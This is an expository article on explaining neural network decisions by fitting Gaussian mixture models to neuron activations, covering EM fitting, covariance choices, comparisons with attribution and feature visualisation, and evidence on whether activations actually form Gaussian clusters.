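# Explaining neural network decisions with Gaussian mixture models of neuron activations

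## Activations, Gaussian mixtures and the explanations they are compared with

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "viaduct". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic units whose numerical settings are learned from labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rule such a network uses to tell a dog from a viaduct, so researchers in explainable AI try to work out after training why a network gave the output it did.

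One family of methods explains a neural network's decisions using statistics of its activations, which are the responses of its internal units. The researcher runs many inputs of one class through the trained network, records the activations, and fits a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) to them. A GMM is a probability distribution made by adding several bell curves together. To explain the decision on a new input, the researcher finds the bell curve that best accounts for that input's activations, shows the training examples under the same curve, and points out where the new input differs from them. Researchers usually compare these explanations with two older kinds, attribution and feature visualisation.

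### Neurons, layers and activation vectors

The arithmetic units are neurons. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review of explanation methods, write the most common type as

$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ w_{0k} + \sum_j a_j w_{jk}\Big)$$

where the $a_j$ are the outputs of neurons one step earlier, $w_{jk}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, and $w_{0k}$ is a constant, the bias. The maximum turns any negative total into zero; engineers call this operation ReLU. The number $a_k$ is the neuron's activation. Training fixes the weights, but every new image produces a new activation.

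A layer is a set of neurons at the same depth in the network, and its activation vector is the list of their activations for one input. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore turns each input into a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, calls this space "activation space".

Networks for images are usually convolutional (CNNs), meaning they run the same detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer of such a network as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, or detector. Each cell is one neuron's activation. A column through the cube at one position holds the activations of every channel there, and a slice at one channel shows where that detector responded.

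In *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020) build a separate activation matrix for each class without changing the trained network. They pass $K$ images of class $c$ through the network and record the activations of $M$ neurons, which gives a matrix with $K$ rows and $M$ columns. Each row is one image's activation vector. Each column contains one neuron's activations across all $K$ images and can be plotted as a histogram. Because each matrix covers only one class, its rows differ only through variation within that class, such as the difference between close-ups of dogs' faces and images of whole dogs.

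A Gaussian mixture can represent only activations that occur in the images it is fitted to. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* lists the same limitation for its map, which is made from the activations of a million photographs in the ImageNet training set. If a mixture's training set contains no swimming dogs, no component will represent them, however the network might respond to one.

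### The mixture density and responsibilities

Suppose a neuron's activation sits near 0.2 for most pictures of dogs and near 1.0 for the rest. A single bell curve would centre itself somewhere in between and describe neither group. A Gaussian mixture gives each group its own curve:

$$p(x) = w_1\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_1, \sigma_1^2) + w_2\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_2, \sigma_2^2) + \dots + w_T\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_T, \sigma_T^2)$$

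Here $\mathcal{N}(x; \mu_t, \sigma_t^2)$ is the Gaussian density with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, and the weights $w_t$ are positive and sum to one. Each of the $T$ Gaussians is called a component. One can generate an activation from the mixture by picking component $t$ with probability $w_t$ and then drawing a number from that Gaussian.

An explanation needs the recipe in reverse. Given an activation $x$, which component did it come from? Bayes' rule supplies the probability, known as the responsibility of component $t$ for $x$:

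$$r_t(x) = \frac{w_t\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_t, \sigma_t^2)}{\sum_{s} w_s\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_s, \sigma_s^2)}$$

It is worth doing one neuron by hand. Let the weights be 0.6 and 0.4, the means 0.2 and 1.0, and the standard deviations 0.1 and 0.3, and take an activation of 0.5. The first Gaussian has density 0.044 at that point and the second 0.332. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.0266 and 0.1326, and so

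$$r_2(0.5) = \frac{0.1326}{0.0266 + 0.1326} \approx 0.83$$

The activation of 0.5 belongs to the second component with probability about 0.83, even though it is closer to the first mean, because the second component is wider. It lies three standard deviations above the first mean and less than two below the second.

Responsibilities only compare the components with each other. An activation of 3.0 in the same neuron belongs to the second component with a probability indistinguishable from one, because it is even less likely under the first. The density $p(3.0)$ is about $10^{-10}$, compared with 0.16 at 0.5. An activation can therefore be very unusual and still be assigned confidently, so any method for flagging odd cases has to use the density as well.

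### Fitting the mixture

We still have to estimate the means, variances and weights from data. This is circular because the responsibilities depend on these parameters, and the natural estimates of the parameters depend on the responsibilities. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess at the parameters, then alternates between computing the responsibilities and re-estimating the parameters. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives a common starting guess, which takes the means from k-means, a cruder clustering algorithm, and sets equal weights and unit variances.

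The E-step computes the responsibilities of every component for every data point, using the current parameters. The M-step then holds those responsibilities fixed and re-estimates the parameters as weighted averages. In one dimension, with $N$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the updates are

$$\mu_t = \frac{\sum_n r_t(x_n)\, x_n}{\sum_n r_t(x_n)}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{\sum_n r_t(x_n)(x_n - \mu_t)^2}{\sum_n r_t(x_n)}, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n r_t(x_n)$$

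Every point contributes to each component's update in proportion to that component's responsibility for it. For example, suppose the worked neuron had only three activations in its dataset, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2. With the neuron's current parameters, the second component's responsibilities for them are 0.004, 0.83 and almost 1. The M-step lowers the second component's mean from 1.0 to 0.88, because the point at 0.5 counts mostly toward that component, and raises its weight from 0.4 to 0.61. The first component's mean drops from 0.2 to 0.16. The E-step then recomputes the responsibilities with the new values.

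No round of EM lowers the likelihood of the data. *Task-Parameterized Imitation Learning with Time-Sensitive Constraints* (2023), a robotics paper, gives this guarantee along with the general form of the updates. However, EM converges to a local optimum, as *Revisiting k-means* (2011) points out, so different starting guesses can produce different sets of components. The likelihood can also grow without limit in a meaningless solution, where a component is centred exactly on one data point and its variance shrinks towards zero. Software usually prevents this by setting a minimum variance.

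EM also does not determine the number of components. Stano and colleagues set $T = 2$ because they saw at most two peaks in the histograms they examined, and this choice replaces each histogram with six numbers. A researcher can also try several values and compare them using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Even with a good choice, each component does not necessarily correspond to a distinct kind of input, because a mixture will cover a single lopsided cloud of points with several Gaussians if that fits better. How close activations are to Gaussian therefore has to be tested on data.

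### Full covariance, diagonal covariance and k-means

For a whole activation vector, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. A full covariance matrix records how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. For $d$ neurons that takes $d(d+1)/2$ numbers, so a layer of 1,000 neurons needs 500,500 for each component, far too many to estimate reliably from a class with about a thousand training images. A diagonal matrix keeps only the 1,000 variances, but it assumes that the neurons vary independently within each component.

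*Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues, 2021) uses diagonal covariance matrices for fully connected layers, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, and adds a correction for ReLU. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so many activations are exactly zero, a pattern that a Gaussian doesn't fit. The model therefore draws a hidden value from a Gaussian and sets it to zero if it is negative.

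A low-rank covariance lies between the two extremes. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models, gives each component the covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$, where $W_k$ has only ten columns and $\Psi$ is a diagonal noise matrix shared by all components. In the 1,000-neuron example, this would require 10,000 numbers per component plus 1,000 shared ones, and the model would still capture the main directions in which neurons vary together. The paper fits mixtures of up to 32,000 components by gradient descent on the likelihood instead of EM, using k-means to set the starting means.

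The k-means algorithm is a simpler relative of these methods. It assigns each point entirely to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. *An Algorithmic Introduction to Clustering* (2020) derives it from EM by giving every component the same spherical covariance $\epsilon I$ and letting $\epsilon$ go to zero. The responsibility of the nearest mean then goes to one and the others go to zero, for any nonzero weights. *Revisiting k-means* gives the same limit. According to *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026), Lücke and Forster obtained k-means without this limit in 2019, as an exact approximation scheme for spherical mixtures at finite variance.

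K-means and a Gaussian mixture can group the same activation differently. If the k-means centres are at 0.2 and 1.0, the means for the neuron in the worked example, the boundary between the clusters is halfway, at 0.6, while the mixture's boundary is at about 0.45. An activation of 0.5 therefore belongs to the first cluster under k-means but to the second component under the mixture, so a viewer who asks for similar training examples would get different pictures from the two methods. K-means also has no widths or weights, so it provides no density for measuring how unusual an activation is.

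### What can go into the mixture

The mathematics does not determine what $x$ should be. Researchers have fitted mixtures to different quantities, and which question they can answer with the result depends on that choice.

- One neuron's activations across the images of a class. The question is whether this neuron has distinct modes of response within the class, and which mode a given image sets off. This is cheap and easy to plot, but a separate mixture for each neuron ignores how neurons vary together.
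- The activation vector of a whole layer. Here each image is a single point, and its component indicates what kind of dog picture this is, taken as a whole.
- The column of channels at one image position. Konforti and colleagues treat a convolutional layer of height $H$, width $W$ and $D$ channels as $H \times W$ separate vectors of length $D$, all sharing one set of components. Now the question is what kind of thing the network registers at this spot. One image will usually fall into many components at once, an eye here and a patch of fur there.
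- A language model's activation vector at one token, that is, at one word or fragment of a word. No class labels come into it, and the component indicates what sort of word or context this is. Shafran and colleagues found narrow components, such as one centred on the token "National", and broad ones, such as a region covering several genres of film. The balance differed between models: most components stayed broad in Llama-3.1-8B even with 32,000 of them, whereas in Gemma-2-2B a larger number shifted the balance towards narrow ones.
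- A vector of relevances, which are scores for how much each neuron or channel contributed to the output. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) fits one mixture per class to such vectors, and its components stand for typical ways of arriving at the class. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) does much the same for networks that outline or locate objects, after summing the relevances over all image positions to get one number per channel.

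Relevances are worth computing because a strong activation may not matter to the output. For example, a channel may respond strongly to grass in every picture of a dog while the "dog" score hardly depends on that channel. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, make this objection to choosing example images by activation, and it also applies to clustering by activation.

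### Attribution

Relevances come from attribution, which explains one output by scoring the contribution of each input feature. For a classifier with output $f(x)$, an attribution is a list of scores $R_i$, one per pixel, and the usual display is a heat map over the image. In the simplest version, which Samek and colleagues use to introduce the idea, one picks a nearby reference input $\tilde{x}$ with output zero and approximates $f$ by a straight line from there:

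$$f(x) \approx \sum_i [\nabla f(\tilde{x})]_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = \sum_i R_i$$

A feature gets a large score only if it differs from its reference value and the output is sensitive to it. This scoring becomes unreliable in deep networks, partly because the gradient varies almost like noise from one input to the next and partly because good reference points are hard to find.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids the straight-line approximation to the whole network by working through it one layer at a time. The network first runs forwards as usual. The output score then becomes the starting relevance, and each neuron hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. In its plainest form the rule is

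$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{w_{0k} + \sum_{i} a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

Suppose a neuron has relevance 2 and two inputs, which contributed 3 and 1 to its total. The inputs receive relevance in proportion to their contributions, 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance therefore stays the same from one layer to the next, which is the conservation rule, $\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k$. Samek and colleagues state this rule for networks without bias terms, a condition that other descriptions often omit. If the neuron also had a bias of 1, the inputs would receive 1.2 and 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 would stay with the bias. As the procedure works back to the pixels, it gives every intermediate neuron a relevance score, and a mixture of relevances is fitted to these scores.

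A heat map shows which part of an image mattered to a network's decision, but not what the network detected there. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. It placed three people in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60 and over, and the heat map highlighted the eyes in all three cases. The differences appeared only when they split the relevance by channel. The network had responded to large round irises in the child, more visible white of the eye in the young adult, and heavy wrinkles and tear sacs in the oldest person.

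### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation starts from the other end. It picks a part of the network and generates an input that excites it as much as possible. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) writes the objective for neuron $i$ in layer $l$ of a network with weights $\theta$ as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ a_i^l(\theta, x)$$

One starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to raise the activation, changes all of them a little, and repeats many times. The same procedure works for a whole channel or for a class. For a class $c$, Stano and colleagues maximise $\log p(c \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, where the second term penalises extreme pixel values.

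The optimisation needs some such constraint. According to *Feature Visualization*, without one it produces a kind of optical illusion for networks, full of high-frequency patterns that never occur in photographs. Common remedies are to penalise those patterns, to jitter and rotate the image between steps, or to search only among images that a separate generative model can produce. The last gives the most natural images, but it may be unclear which parts came from the generative model.

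Even a clean optimised image usually shows a single extreme case. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies, a mix that became visible only when the optimisation had to produce several dissimilar images. The article also mentions an early attempt by Wei and colleagues to show variety within a class by clustering activations over the training set and generating an image for each cluster centre. This is close to a mixture method, but it uses optimised images, while later work mostly shows real training examples.

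### One photograph, three outputs

Imagine a photograph of a dog swimming in a lake, with only its head above the water, and a classifier that correctly returns "dog".

Attribution produces a heat map for this photograph, which might be bright on the muzzle and eyes and dim on the water. The map shows where the evidence lies, but the viewer has to guess whether the muzzle's shape, its colour or the wet fur mattered.

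To use feature visualisation, one first chooses a unit, such as the channel with the highest activation in this photograph. The result is a synthetic picture of what that channel responds to, here drooping ears. The picture would be the same for any other photograph that activated the channel, so it contains nothing specific to this lake or dog.

The mixture gives this activation vector a 0.95 probability of belonging to a component that accounts for 4% of the training images of dogs. The nearest examples are a retriever with a stick in its mouth and two spaniels in a river. A list of the channels in which the vector is farthest from the component's mean might also show that this dog is darker than most dogs in the component. A viewer learns what kind of case this is, and that the network's activations separate swimming dogs from other dogs, which neither a heat map nor a synthetic picture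 of ears would reveal. But the membership probability would be the same whether the water raised the "dog" score, lowered it or made no difference, because a mixture of activations contains no information about how the network computed its output from them.

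## Whether activations form Gaussian clusters

Mixture-fitting software returns as many components as the researcher asks for, even when the data have no separate clusters. An explanation such as "this photograph belongs with the swimming dogs" is therefore valid only if the activations of a class form clusters and a Gaussian describes each cluster reasonably well.

### Measurements on language models

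The most direct test of the bell shape comes from language models. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran labelled texts through Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT and collected each neuron's activations separately for each label. The texts were film reviews (IMDB and SST2), short messages expressing one of six emotions, news items in four categories (AG-News) and encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories (DBPedia-14).

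They computed three statistics for each class and each neuron in Llama and GPT-2. Skewness, the average cube of the standardised activations, is zero for a symmetric distribution. Kurtosis, their average fourth power, is 3 for a normal distribution, higher when the tails are heavy, and lower when the distribution is flat or has two peaks. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the activations and that of a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. They counted a neuron as practically normal if this gap was at most 0.1.

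| Dataset | Average kurtosis, Llama | Share within 0.1, Llama | Average kurtosis, GPT-2 | Share within 0.1, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.93 | 0.9995 | 3.66 | 1.0000 |
| SST2 | 3.59 | 0.9993 | 3.20 | 1.0000 |
| Emotions | 3.16 | 0.9988 | 3.02 | 0.9446 |
| AG-News | 3.41 | 0.9995 | 3.21 | 0.9918 |
| DBPedia-14 | 3.99 | 0.9133 | 3.94 | 0.9782 |

Average skewness was within 0.01 of zero in all ten cases. The fit improves with depth. In GPT-2 on AG-News, 79% of neurons in the first of twelve layers met the threshold, compared with 95% in the second and 99% in the last. Average kurtosis fell from 3.93 in the first layer to 3.21 in the last, with a small rise in the middle layers.

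A bell curve for each class helps tell classes apart only if the curves sit in different places. Haider and colleagues report that in GPT-2 the curves lie on top of each other in early layers, begin to separate around layers 5 and 6, and move further apart in later layers. They describe the overlap between concepts as minimal in the abstract, but they measured much more in some cases. For BERT on DBPedia-14, 86% of the pairwise comparisons between classes had an overlap below 25%. For Llama on the emotion messages, only 4% did, and 42% had an overlap above 75%. One possible reason is that the BERT and GPT-2 models had been fine-tuned on these classification tasks, whereas Llama saw only a few examples in its prompt. Haider and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the distributions still partly overlap.

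### Clusters that pass the normality test

These measurements support one Gaussian per class, whereas an explanation by subclass needs several Gaussians within a class. If a single Gaussian described each neuron's activations within a class perfectly, examining neurons one at a time would reveal no subclasses, but the three statistics are too coarse to establish that the fit is perfect.

If half of a neuron's activations for a class come from one unit-variance Gaussian and half from another whose mean is four standard deviations away, the histogram has two obvious peaks, and the valley between them is only about a quarter of their height. Yet the largest gap from the matching normal distribution is about 0.099, so this neuron counts as practically normal. With the 2,000 texts per class that Haider and colleagues used for Llama, a conventional test at the 5% level would reject normality at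 a gap of roughly 0.02. They chose the looser threshold deliberately, because large samples of real data rarely pass a strict test. That is a fair reason, but the looser test cannot rule out the structure that a mixture is meant to find.

This neuron's kurtosis is 1.72, which would show that its activations aren't Gaussian. But the paper reports kurtosis averaged over neurons, and an average can hide neurons like this one. Llama's average of 3.41 on AG-News would be the same if a tenth of the neurons had a kurtosis of 1.72 and the rest averaged 3.6.

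Small subclasses are even easier to miss. If 4% of a class, like the swimming dogs in the earlier example, lie four standard deviations above the rest in some neuron, the KS gap is only about 0.064. The neuron's skewness of 1.1 should reveal the subclass, but if the same inputs lie four standard deviations below the rest in another neuron, that neuron's skewness is −1.1 and the two average to zero. An average skewness near zero therefore shows only that positive and negative skews balance across neurons, not that each neuron's activations are symmetric.

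The choice of texts may also make the activations look more Gaussian than they are. For Llama, the researchers kept only examples that the model classified correctly, which probably removed some unusual examples that would have formed a small cluster or a heavy tail.

Activation vectors can form sharply separated clusters even when each neuron's histogram looks normal, which favours the mixture methods. For example, suppose the means of two subclasses differ by half a standard deviation in each of 1,000 independently varying neurons. Each neuron's histogram would look like one bell curve, with a kurtosis of about 2.99, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. But in the full space the two means would be $0.5\sqrt{1000} \approx 16$ standard deviations apart, so a mixture fitted to whole vectors could separate the groups almost perfectly, given enough data.

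Activations may also vary gradually within a class, without forming clusters. Haider and colleagues looked at texts from the top, middle and bottom of a neuron's activation range for one class. For a neuron they associate with science and technology news, texts near the top involved subscription plans and mobile-phone orders, those near the mean were about microprocessors, and those near the bottom included a story on mice engineered to run marathons. This suggests a gradual shift from business through technology towards sport, with no boundary where a second component would begin. The evidence is weak, though, because they drew only ten texts at each point and had a language model name the common theme after telling it which part of the range the texts came from.

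### Zeros from ReLU

The values in these experiments come from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. They can be positive or negative. The activations of an image classifier have usually passed through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so the near-normal shapes do not carry over to them.

Suppose that a neuron's values before ReLU follow a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5. About 34% of them are negative, and ReLU sets these to zero. An ordinary Gaussian fitted to the resulting activations has mean 0.32 and standard deviation 0.36, and it puts 19% of its probability below zero, where no activation can occur. This neuron fails even the lenient threshold, with a KS gap of 0.19.

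Adding a second component makes the problem worse. The new component fits the zeros, and because they are all identical, its variance shrinks toward zero. This is the degenerate solution again, this time with a third of the data assigned to the component. The software's minimum variance then sets the component's width, and the neuron's two "modes" are just its inactive and active states.

The correction that Konforti and colleagues use, a rectified Gaussian, repairs the model by treating each zero as a hidden negative value. If the hidden values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the likelihood of an activation $x$ has two parts:

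$$P(x = 0) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad p(x) = \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu, \sigma^2) \ \text{ for } x > 0$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The spike at zero now has a finite probability, 0.34 in the example, and cannot drive the likelihood to infinity by itself.

Fitting still uses EM, with one extra step. A positive activation equals its hidden value. For a zero, the algorithm substitutes the average of the hidden values that would have produced it, which is about −0.33 here. Averaging these substitutes with the positive activations recovers the original mean of 0.2. The variance update needs a similar correction because the hidden values behind the zeros differ from one another.

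Konforti and colleagues used this model for a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For convolutional networks they switched to ordinary Gaussians, as part of a simpler model that could handle the larger number of activation vectors. A weakness of the first model is that only the positive side of the hidden curve is observable. The negative side is therefore an extrapolation, and the model cannot distinguish zeros that are the tail of one group from zeros that form a second group for which the neuron is off.

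### Neural collapse

Some theory suggests that looking for subclasses in the last layer of a well-trained classifier is hopeless. Engineers often continue training after a network has stopped making errors on its training images, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this period in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and recorded the last-layer activations during training.

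Write $h_{i,c}$ for the activation vector of image $i$ in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ for the average vector of that class. The within-class covariance is

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname*{Ave}_{i,c}\,\big(h_{i,c} - \mu_c\big)\big(h_{i,c} - \mu_c\big)^\top$$

Neural collapse is the tendency of $\Sigma_W$ to shrink towards zero, so that all training images of a class end up at nearly the same point. Papyan and colleagues measured the ratio of $\Sigma_W$ to the spread of the class means, and it kept falling well after training errors had vanished. The class means also became equally long and equally far apart. With ten classes, the angle between any two means, measured from the overall average, is about 96 degrees. The network's decisions came to agree with the rule of picking the class whose mean is nearest.

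At that end point, the whole dataset is a mixture with one tiny component per class. A mixture fitted within the class "dog" would have no subgroups to separate, and naming the component would just repeat the label.

Real networks don't collapse completely. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse begins before the training error reaches zero and then proceeds gradually. How far it goes depends on the size of the network, the loss and the optimisation, according to work summarised in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). Papyan and colleagues did not use data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images. Their result also concerns only the last layer, while researchers can fit a mixture to earlier layers too.

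A small spread in activations can still have structure. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five coarse labels until it converged. The activations appeared to collapse onto five points, but when they clustered the remaining variation without using labels, they could reconstruct the original ten classes.

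This agrees with how a Gaussian mixture behaves under rescaling. If training divides every deviation from the class mean by 100, the best-fitting means and standard deviations shrink by the same factor and the responsibilities do not change. Collapse would prevent the mixture from separating subclasses only if the differences between them shrank faster than the noise around them, or if they fell below the minimum variance the software allows. Standardising the activations within each class before fitting removes most of the second risk.

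Collapse on the training images also does not imply collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse its test images in the same way, and that in several settings stronger collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data. A mixture fitted to collapsed training activations has very narrow components, so ordinary new photographs will fall far outside them and all look unusual. Fitting the mixture to held-out images of the class avoids this problem but leaves fewer images to fit.

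### The random-matrix result

*Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures* (Seddik, Louart and colleagues, 2020) seems to prove the opposite, that activations do behave like a Gaussian mixture. The theorem is weaker than the title suggests, at least for interpreting individual clusters. The paper considers images made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random Gaussian noise into realistic pictures.

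The argument starts from the noise. A GAN transforms it through a series of steps, and the classifier then adds more steps of its own. Each step is Lipschitz, meaning that it can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Gaussian noise is "concentrated", and Lipschitz steps preserve this property. A random vector $x$ is concentrated if, for every function $f$ that changes no faster than its input,

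$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E} f(x)| > t\big) \le C e^{-(t/\sigma)^q}$$

with constants that do not grow with the number of dimensions. So the activation vectors of GAN images are concentrated too, provided that the overall stretching factor stays under control.

The theorem then concerns the Gram matrix $G = \frac{1}{p} X^\top X$, which contains the inner product of the activation vectors for every pair of images, divided by the number of neurons $p$. As the numbers of neurons and images grow in proportion, with a bounded number of classes, the eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors of $G$ come to depend only on each class's mean and covariance. They therefore match those of a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances. Several standard algorithms, including spectral clustering and some support vector machines, use the data only through $G$, so they behave as they would if the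 activations came from that mixture.

Seddik and colleagues tested the Gaussian prediction on 1,500 images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers, using three well-known image classifiers. The eigenvalues matched the prediction for BigGAN's images and also for real ImageNet photographs, which the theorem does not cover.

None of this implies that a neuron's histogram is normal. A vector whose entries are independent and uniformly distributed on an interval is also concentrated and gives the same eigenvalues in the limit, but each of its histograms is flat. The assumptions also exclude the subclasses an explanation is meant to reveal. If a class contained two groups that moved further apart as the dimension grew, position along the line joining them would be one of the permitted functions $f$, and its values would form two distant clusters instead of staying near their average. One would have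 to treat the two groups as separate classes before applying the theorem.

*The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) narrows the result further. It reviews this literature and distinguishes eigenvalues, whose behaviour is insensitive to the shape of the data under broad conditions, from trained classifiers. For mixtures, the earlier proofs about classifiers need an additional assumption within each class, and the paper studies a family of mixtures for which the Gaussian prediction of classification performance fails. The result is still of modest use for explanation, because means and covariances are often enough to predict how simple algorithms will treat the activations as a group.

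### How clusters form within a class during training

Class labels don't distinguish one dog from another, so if clusters within a class exist, something else in training must create or preserve them. Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, found a mechanism in a deliberately simple setting. They built 30 patterns, each with 5 active entries out of 500, added Gaussian noise and divided the patterns between two classes. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons learned to distinguish the classes without pattern labels.

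Each influential neuron's average value before ReLU was tracked for every pattern. Within one of the two classes, values that started higher rose during training and values that started lower fell. Some neurons came to separate patterns of the same class more strongly than they separated the two classes. The random starting weights determined which patterns produced high values in each neuron, so different neurons specialised in different patterns, and the network as a whole still classified them all correctly.

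Peiffer and colleagues trace the effect to ReLU and to difficult examples. ReLU has zero slope for negative values, so an example that leaves a neuron inactive contributes nothing to the update of that neuron's weights. As a result, a pattern that often activates the neuron reinforces itself. Most examples become easy early in training, and the remaining loss comes mainly from examples whose noise makes them resemble the other class. From about the sixth pass through the data, these examples dominate the updates. They weaken the neuron's response to patterns that activate it only weakly, even though strengthening that response would help classification. When the researchers removed ReLU, reduced the noise or left only one hidden neuron, the separation within the class disappeared and accuracy dropped to about 80%.

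The mechanism changes how one should interpret the zeros in an image classifier. Training pushes the losing patterns downwards, and some of their examples end up below zero, where ReLU sets them all to zero. A neuron's on and off states may therefore reflect real subclasses, in which case a single rectified Gaussian would wrongly describe the off state as the lower tail of one group. The mechanism might also explain the two peaks that Stano and colleagues saw in their histograms. But nobody has shown this, and a hidden layer trained on synthetic masks differs greatly from an ImageNet classifier. The paper on this mechanism argues that the effect extends to ordinary networks based on related findings, such as an earlier result by two of its authors that networks generalise better when they differentiate more within classes.

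### Covariances and the shortage of images

Even if activations form perfect Gaussian clusters, a class has too few images to estimate a full covariance matrix reliably. For a layer of 512 neurons, the matrix has 131,328 distinct parameters, and an ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images.

With a single component, the covariance estimate exists but is badly distorted. Suppose the true cloud is round, with variance 1 in every direction. Random matrix theory predicts that the covariance matrix estimated from 1,300 images will have variances ranging from about 0.14 to 2.65, so the cloud appears 19 times as variable in one direction as in another. The density divides squared deviations by these variances, so it gives the most weight to directions whose variance is underestimated. A new image from the same distribution will have a squared distance from the mean that is, on average,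 about 1.65 times what it should be, so it will look more unusual than it is.

The covariance estimate can fail when the mixture has several components. If three components share the images equally, each has about 433 images, which is fewer than the number of neurons. The estimated covariance matrix then has zero variance in some directions, so the Gaussian density is undefined. Software avoids the error by adding a small constant to the diagonal, but the estimated variance in those directions then depends only on the constant.

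A diagonal matrix avoids this, since 433 images can estimate 512 variances well enough, but its independence assumption distorts the responsibilities. If ten neurons respond to the same wet fur and each favours the swimming component by a factor of 2, a diagonal model multiplies the factors and gives odds of 1,024 to 1, when the evidence supports only about 2 to 1. Responsibilities from diagonal mixtures on wide layers are therefore often closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence justifies. Diagonal models also fit clusters poorly when they lie at an angle to the axes. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together, the points form a long diagonal streak that takes several axis-aligned components to cover, and a viewer could easily mistake these components for several kinds of dog.

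Shafran and colleagues used a low-rank covariance, in a model known as a mixture of factor analysers. This covariance can represent the streak with a single component and remains invertible, but the user still has to choose the number of directions. Alternatives include sharing one covariance matrix among all components, or first projecting the activations onto a few dozen directions of greatest variance. Projection takes little computation, but it may discard the direction that distinguishes a small subclass if overall variance in that direction is low.

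### Choosing the number of components

The usual tool for choosing the number of components is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). One fits the mixture with several values of $T$ and picks the fit with the lowest

$$\mathrm{BIC} = m \ln N - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

where $m$ is the number of free parameters, $N$ the number of images and $\hat{L}$ the maximised likelihood. The first term penalises size and the second rewards fit.

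This works well for a single neuron. A second component adds three parameters, so with 1,300 images it must raise the log-likelihood by about 11 to be worth including. For the two-humped neuron that passed the KS threshold, it would raise the log-likelihood by about 220. Comparing one-component and two-component fits for each neuron would be a much more sensitive test of the language-model measurements than the 0.1 threshold.

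For a whole layer, the number of clusters BIC selects depends heavily on the covariance model. With full covariance matrices over 512 neurons, each extra component adds 131,841 parameters, including its mean and weight. To lower BIC, it would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 364 per image. Few real subclasses could do that, so BIC will nearly always select a single component. With diagonal matrices, an extra component adds 1,025 parameters and needs a gain of only 2.8 per image. BIC will then tend to keep adding components, partly to make up for the correlations that the diagonal model leaves out. The same activations could therefore yield one cluster with full matrices and dozens with diagonal ones. BIC's derivation also assumes many more data points than parameters, a condition whole-layer mixtures on a single ImageNet class rarely meet.

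A mixture chosen by BIC can still split one lopsided cluster into several components. The integrated completed likelihood, a variant of BIC, adds a penalty when it is unclear which component a point belongs to, so well-separated components score better. Another option is to choose the mixture with BIC and then merge components that overlap.

Researchers have often chosen the number of components by other means. Konforti and colleagues chose 40 per layer for their fully connected network after preliminary tests. For the larger image classifiers, they used 100, 200, 450 and 1,500 components in four successive modelled layers, numbers limited by their graphics card's memory. The 1,500 components in the deepest of these layers are therefore not an estimate of how many kinds of thing the layer distinguishes.

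## Tests with planted subclasses: binary codes from single-neuron mixtures

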